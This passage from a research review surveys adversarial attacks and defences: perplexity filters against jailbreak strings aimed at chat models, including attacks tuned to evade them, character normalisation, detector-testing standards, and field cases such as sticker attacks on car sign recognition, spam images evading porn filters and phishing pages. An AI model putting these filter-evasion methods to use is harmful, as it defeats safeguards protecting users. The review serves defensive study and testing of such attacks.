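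*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two perplexity filters on prompts with 20-token strings designed to jailbreak chat models. One filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other measured it ten tokens at a time so that a long normal passage could not hide a short strange one. Across five models, at most 1% of the attack prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and none passed the ten-token filter.

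On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token filter flagged 8.9%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that computer code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms because they naturally have high perplexity.

Jain and colleagues then made the attack aim for low perplexity as well. The new strings nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the ten-token filter, and they were hardly better at jailbreaking than no string at all. Shortening the strings to ten tokens improved the results, with 52% of attacks jailbreaking the model and 32% passing the ten-token filter. Jain and colleagues attribute the filter's relative strength to the weakness of the search methods available in 2023, so better methods could make the filter less effective.

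Fluent attacks are much harder to catch. The Gemini study found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity-based detection on fluent documents designed to degrade the answers of systems that look up information before responding. The AUC was 54.8% on one set of questions and 76.0% on another. On financial questions it was only 19.7%, because the adversarial documents had a lower average perplexity (11.4) than the genuine ones (20.1).

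These tests did not include word-by-word synonym attacks. An awkward replacement such as "mechanised engineer" should be easier to catch than a natural one, but a filter strict enough to catch single odd words would also flag many harmless typos.

### Character normalisation

Look-alike and invisible characters are easier to deal with because a service can convert text to a standard form before the model reads it. Which edits this removes depends on the conversion rules.

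| Edit | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Full-width or decorative versions of a letter | Unicode's compatibility normalisation |
| Cyrillic letter in an English word | A table of look-alikes |
| Invisible characters | Deleting them |
| Backspaces | Applying them, so that they delete the extra letters |
| Misspellings and synonyms | None of these rules |

Unicode normalisation does not convert a Cyrillic "е" to the Latin "e" it resembles. Converting every look-alike would damage Russian text, so a safer rule changes only words that mix alphabets. Deleting all invisible characters can also damage Persian spelling and split some emoji.

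Normalisation can also serve as a detector if a service compares the model's answers before and after normalising the input, as in feature squeezing. If removing an invisible character changes the answer from "harmless" to "spam", the message is worth checking.

Few measured error rates exist for these rules. In tests by Boucher and colleagues, some tokenizers apparently discarded invisible characters, which suggests that deleting these characters works against attacks that insert them. The tests do not show how often deletion would change the model's answer to a harmless message.

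### Standards for testing a detector

A trial against known attacks estimates how often a detector will catch people who run those attacks without trying to evade the detector. This estimate is useful if many attackers use public programs unchanged, but it cannot show how well the detector would work against someone who knows about it. An adaptive attack, which is designed to evade the detector, proves that the detector has a weakness if it succeeds, but it may fail only because it was badly designed.

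Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers test each detector against the strongest known attacks, including ones made for that detector, and on more than handwritten digits. They also ask designers to publish their code, which was missing for seven of the ten detectors they studied.

They recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector could catch every attack by flagging every input. For the service with 10 million daily requests, the usual false positive rate of 5% would mean 500,000 false alarms a day. A rate of 1% would still mean 100,000, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier would then catch only 22% to 29% of the L∞ attacks designed against it.

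Designers should also fix a detector's settings before the final test. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes a re-test of AmI, a detector for face-recognition models, on 6,705 adversarial examples. The attack worked against AmI at its default settings, and AmI's high detection rate depended on adjusting one of them.

Independent tests take skill and time, which may be why few recent detectors have had them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how well language models can break published image defences on their own. A system that did this reliably could test new detectors much sooner, but its failure to break a detector would be no better evidence of security than a failed attack by the detector's designers.

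## What has been observed in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far tested a model on its own. In a product, the model is usually part of a larger system that may also store earlier results, apply fixed rules or send difficult cases to a person. An attack that fools the model may therefore fail against the product. Researchers have tested this by attacking products, and a few have studied what spammers and fraudsters send.

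### Early tests of products

Cloud image services were convenient early targets because anyone can open an account and send pictures. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) studied the image detectors offered by companies such as Google, Amazon and Baidu, which it describes as more complicated and less studied than classifiers. Like the transfer tests described earlier, such work tests the provider's whole service, including any resizing before the picture reaches the model. For the provider's customers, though, the service is only one part of a larger system. A forum that uses it to screen uploads may also check the account's history or let users report a picture.

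*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Without access to the car's model, the researchers altered and printed speed-limit signs that consistently fooled its perception system in real driving conditions. This shows that such an attack can work outside the laboratory, but a test of one system is little evidence of how common the weakness is.

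### Traffic signs and four production cars

Five years later, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result belongs to which car, so they call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

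The team reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a model. They built each attack on two surrogate models and tried it on every combination of car and sign, which gave 30 tests. In each test, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign at the point where the driver needed it.

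| Attack | Transfer rate in its original paper | Tests in which it fooled the car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attack tests, 28 failed on all three runs, and the other two hid a stop sign from C2 on all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Laboratory transfer rates did not rank the attacks correctly. The attack with the highest rate never worked, although its designers had reported fooling a commercial car.

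These tests covered the complete recognition function, from the camera to the display, but not what the car or its driver would do after missing a sign. They also don't rule out attacks that work only some of the time. An attack that succeeds half the time would fail three times in a row in one test out of eight.

The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide, because the attack had to work for longer as the car approached. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than five seconds at 25 miles per hour.

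Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because it includes every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's car models behave like the one tested. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, excluding it would lower the share to about 19%, even under that assumption.

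### How a car's memory changes the odds

One reason for the failures may be that some cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there, and discarded the detection only after passing the sign's position, however long that took. C1 did not store the detection.

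To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. To make the car see a false sign, it has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments and the attack has an independent chance p of working at each. Its chances of success are then

hiding a sign: pⁿ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time because it must work at all five, while creating a false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time because it need only work once. A laboratory test that averages over video frames would give 50% for both. The true gap should be smaller, because consecutive frames look alike and the moments are therefore not independent. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that some hiding attacks with reported success rates of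 about 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less once they took the system's memory into account, even when the attacker had the model's weights.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however, because C1, the only car without it, withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. C2 remembered stop signs and was the only car that any attack fooled. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably also mattered. The road tests also left out false signs, an attack that memory should make easier.

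### Striped patterns and distance

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on the estimation of distance. Some vehicles, drones and robots use two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the shift is larger for nearby objects. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift in pixels, then

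distance = f × B / d.

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 centimetres apart. A shift of 12 pixels between the two pictures means the object is 10 metres away. To measure the shift, the system has to find the same part of the object in both pictures. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 16 pixels and place the object at 7.5 metres, or measure 8 pixels and place it at 15 metres.

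Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of the first vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough. The attack needs no gradient, and an ordinary fence can cause the same error by accident.

The team tested components, using several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a real vehicle at a controlled site. The university names no commercial product. A car on sale might combine the cameras with radar or ignore a brief error. Still, the weakness appeared in every type of system the team tested, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model. The researchers also developed defences, including a software change that recognises repeated patterns and stops the algorithm from choosing a wrong match.

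### Altered images in illicit advertising

Criminals have long altered images to get past automatic filters. Yuan, Tang and colleagues looked for such images in *Stealthy Porn* (2019) on two Chinese sites that ban pornography, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Spammers there post explicit pictures with a web address, a contact name or a QR code for an illicit product. The pictures must get past a filter and still attract customers.

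Yuan and colleagues collected 4,353 images that contained advertising and explicit content and had escaped at least one of four widely available detectors. They drew these from 4,042,698 images in popular posts, a rate of about one in 930. The table shows how the spammers had altered the images. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many images combined several techniques.

| Technique | Share of altered images |
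|---|---|
| Adding noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotating | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changing the colours | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Making it transparent or overlaying another picture | 1.0% |

The changes to the images were plainly visible, yet 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors. Baidu's detector caught 35.5% of the images and Yahoo's caught 39.7%. These detection rates understate how well the detectors worked in general, because Yuan and colleagues left out any image that all four had caught.

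They then searched the collection for images that had escaped every detector with almost no visible change, and found none. To check that their search tool could recognise such images, they used a strong attack to make 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model. The model classified all 200 as harmless, while the search tool flagged 196. This control makes the negative result much more convincing, but the attack targeted only Yahoo's model, so an image optimised against several detectors at once might also have escaped the search tool.

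The spammers' techniques did not require optimisation. Yuan and colleagues applied five of them to 250 ordinary explicit images and found that each could weaken Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Rotating an image by 45 degrees helped it evade detection, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, perhaps because the detectors had been trained on images rotated by right angles. Green images were the hardest to detect, and red images, which are closest to skin colour, were the easiest.

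Of the 1,430 QR codes in the spammers' images from Tieba, 595 were unreadable to a common scanning program but worked in WeChat, the messaging app that the customers used. Someone had evidently altered or selected the codes for a particular QR reader, which takes some trial and error but no knowledge of gradients.

The largest campaign would have stood out in a log because 1,238 of its 1,325 altered images were variants of one picture. It posted the images from 1,314 accounts between April and July 2018, or about one per account, so a detector that keeps a separate history for each customer would have detected nothing unusual. Some accounts that spread these advertisements had been hijacked from ordinary users, so the price of opening a new account would not have deterred the spammers.

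A shared history would help only if its similarity measure could still match images after heavy editing. Blacklight's codes change when an image is rotated or covered in noise. Yuan and colleagues linked the images by matching distinctive details and comparing the contact information advertised in them. But a cluster of variants does not prove that the spammers learned from the filter's outputs, because they may have applied a fixed list of edits to one picture and posted all the results.

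### Phishing pages that a commercial detector missed

A phishing page imitates a well-known site to steal passwords or money. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a security company's deep-learning detector for such pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a detector of this kind works. The detector compares a screenshot of the page with the real sites of brands such as PayPal. If the page is identical to one of them, the detector treats it as genuine. Otherwise, it uses a confidence score for whether the page imitates a brand. It classifies pages with high scores as phishing and those with low scores as harmless. Pages with scores in between go to a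 queue for manual inspection, and users can still open them.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined the phishing pages among the uncertain samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, so they were closer to ordinary errors than to adversarial examples. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 pages that evaded the detector.

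This is direct evidence from a system in use, but the sample contains only pages near the decision boundary. As in the earlier test of low-confidence alarms, a good optimiser could push a page well past the boundary, and the page would then never reach the queue. Attackers could therefore be using better tricks than the crude, nearly successful ones found in the queue.

Many of the phishing pages that evaded the detector would not have fooled people. Draganovic and colleagues received hundreds of pages from a company's queue and judged most of them poorly made. They then showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised some of the pages as suspicious, but the best imitations deceived nearly everyone, including people with expertise in computing. Counting the pages a detector misses therefore overstates the harm, since a phishing page has to get past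 the detector and also deceive the victim.

### Cases in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It includes demonstrations by researchers as well as crimes, so the number of entries is not a count of real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviews eight cases from the catalogue and similar sources. Five involve evading a model, and the other three involve copied models, copied search results or leaked data.

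| Target | Who attacked it | Method | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus program | Researchers | Added text from the product's list of trusted files to malware | No |
| Proofpoint email filter | Researchers | Built a copy of the model and used it to choose wording | Wording guided by a surrogate |
| Face recognition | Researchers | Wore a printed pattern on a hat | Yes |
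| Voice recognition | Researchers | Played a sound while speaking | Yes |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals | Used stolen photographs and deepfakes | No |

The only criminals in the table obtained $77 million through false invoices. They impersonated other people, so the case is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Researchers made both of the optimised perturbations. The table's five cases are far too few to estimate how often criminals use either method, but they are consistent with the studies of advertising and phishing.

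The Proofpoint case most closely resembles the transfer attacks in the earlier experiments. Proofpoint's product wrote its scores into email headers. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected the scores, trained their own model on them, and used it to find wording that the filter would rate more favourably. Spammers have long added such words to their messages, but here a surrogate model chose them. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the case as an adversarial example, while PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which copies the ATLAS record, labels it an exercise.

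Accounts differ on whether the researchers defeated the whole product. According to PromptRiskDB, they used what they had learned to bypass the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says the researchers had studied one spam engine, which customers commonly use with a second scoring service. Raff and colleagues accept this and conclude that no further defence was necessary. However, Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the problem, and if customers only "commonly" used both, some may have relied on the engine alone.

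The Cylance case worries Raff and colleagues more. Home users can buy an antivirus program and take it apart, so an attacker can study the model without sending the company any queries, leaving no trace in its inference log. Raff and colleagues regard more robust models as one of the few workable defences in such cases.

### Why the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. The title of their paper says that real attackers do not compute gradients, but their slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

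A successful attack is unlikely to become a public incident. If an altered image passes a filter, the log records it as harmless and doesn't include the correct label. The company learns of the error only if someone complains or checks the image, and even then they may take it for an ordinary mistake. A transfer attack may leave only one record, which looks like any other.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose the attacks they find. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the phishing pages, and they refer to the company only as "Sigma". Wang and colleagues could publish their results on cars only if they did not link them to manufacturers. Publishing a log of confirmed probing would reveal customers' data and might help later attackers learn what to avoid.

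The analysis of the phishing queue comes close to an analysis of production records, but the queue contains only individual pages. To confirm probing, an analyst would need the requests in order, the model's responses and a way to link accounts, from a service that keeps its records long enough to cover a slow search.

Companies may not be looking for attacks, either. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies in 11 industries, only six of which were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. They also claim, citing studies from 2021 and 2022, that most practitioners are completely unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning. Staff who have never heard of adversarial examples are unlikely to report one. The 2020 study is small and six years old, though, and it measured readiness to build defences, not the number of attacks.

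The negative result from Yuan and colleagues deserves more weight than an empty category in an incident database, which involves no such search. They searched thousands of images that had evaded a filter, and tested whether their method could find the kind they were looking for.

### The case that the threat is small

Sceptics argue that optimised attacks are a poor choice for most criminals because attacks that take less effort also work. At a 2022 research seminar that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, participants from industry repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess". A 2021 contest lends this view some support. Teams had to alter phishing pages until they evaded a detector, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

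Query counts also don't measure the time people spend on an attack. The winning team submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team submitted first. A criminal who can send queries for almost nothing may prefer the faster method. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, academic papers on adversarial attacks seldom give a cost in money and never include the cost of human work.

Deployed systems can be harder to probe than models in experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, whose first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. The system combines the results of several layers and does not respond immediately, so an attacker who changes a picture slightly cannot easily tell what effect the change had.

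In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) think that researchers routinely assume attackers are more capable than they are. They examine a published attack on software that looks for improper access to patients' records. In it, a doctor or nurse makes extra requests to disguise an improper one. The attack assumes access to the detection model and works best with the hospital's complete access log, which contains about 82,500 requests a week.

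A physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 of those requests. When the attacker knew only part of the log, the success rate for the disguising requests fell from 100% to 25%, but the rate for the improper request fell only from 77% to 70%. Someone in the IT department could supply the model and the log, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that such a person could bypass the detector anyway.

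They also object to how researchers judge defences. A new defence usually has to protect the model even if the attacker can send unlimited queries, which rules out the most obvious countermeasure, detecting the queries. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM software library either change the model or filter its inputs. In their view, a stateful detector that catches most probing is useful even if a perfect attacker could evade it.

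Researchers have made similar arguments about software that detects network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot normally query such a system, and that the measurements it uses depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. It describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion attacks are impractical especially against systems whose models keep changing, since an attack prepared on an earlier model may well fail against the current one.

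### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues turn the sceptical argument into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of requests that are adversarial, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

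z = A × p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of requests are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier lost 4.42 points. By this formula, it would be worth using only if at least 4.6% of requests were attacks. For a service with 10 million requests a day, that is more than 460,000 attacks a day.

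The answer changes completely if successful attacks are expensive. When an adversarial error costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

p = z / (k × (A − z) + z).

With k = 100, attacks need to make up only about 0.05% of requests, or some 4,900 a day. k may be far above 100 for a bank that can lose a large payment to a single fraudulent request, and close to 1 for a photo-sorting app. Both thresholds would be somewhat higher in practice, because real attacks still fool robust models more often than ordinary inputs do.

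Another argument against making models robust is that it takes more computation to train them, though how much more is uncertain. Raff and colleagues write that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, far more than the roughly eightfold increase described earlier.

They still recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. For most others, they suggest cheaper measures, such as asking for a second form of identification or having people review a model's decisions.

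### The case for taking it seriously

Attackers who do not compute gradients can still search for adversarial examples, even if only crudely, by repeatedly editing an image and checking the model's answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could follow much the same search strategy as a gradient-based attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. This is an assumption, and the same work found that gradients are good at identifying the changes that matter, so a random search would probably need more attempts. But many of the black-box attacks described earlier also work without the target's gradients.

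Criminals' current methods are also a poor guide to what they will do when those methods stop working. Spammers can rely on rotation and blur as long as filters handle these distortions poorly. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their ordinary security and their models, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

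The attacks succeeded in two of 30 tests on cars, so a vandal who tried one of the published attacks against a randomly chosen car would probably achieve nothing. A manufacturer, however, has to consider the result for its own car, and on C2, stickers designed on a public surrogate model hid a stop sign on every run. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to C2's manufacturer, which could not have learned of it from the average success rate.
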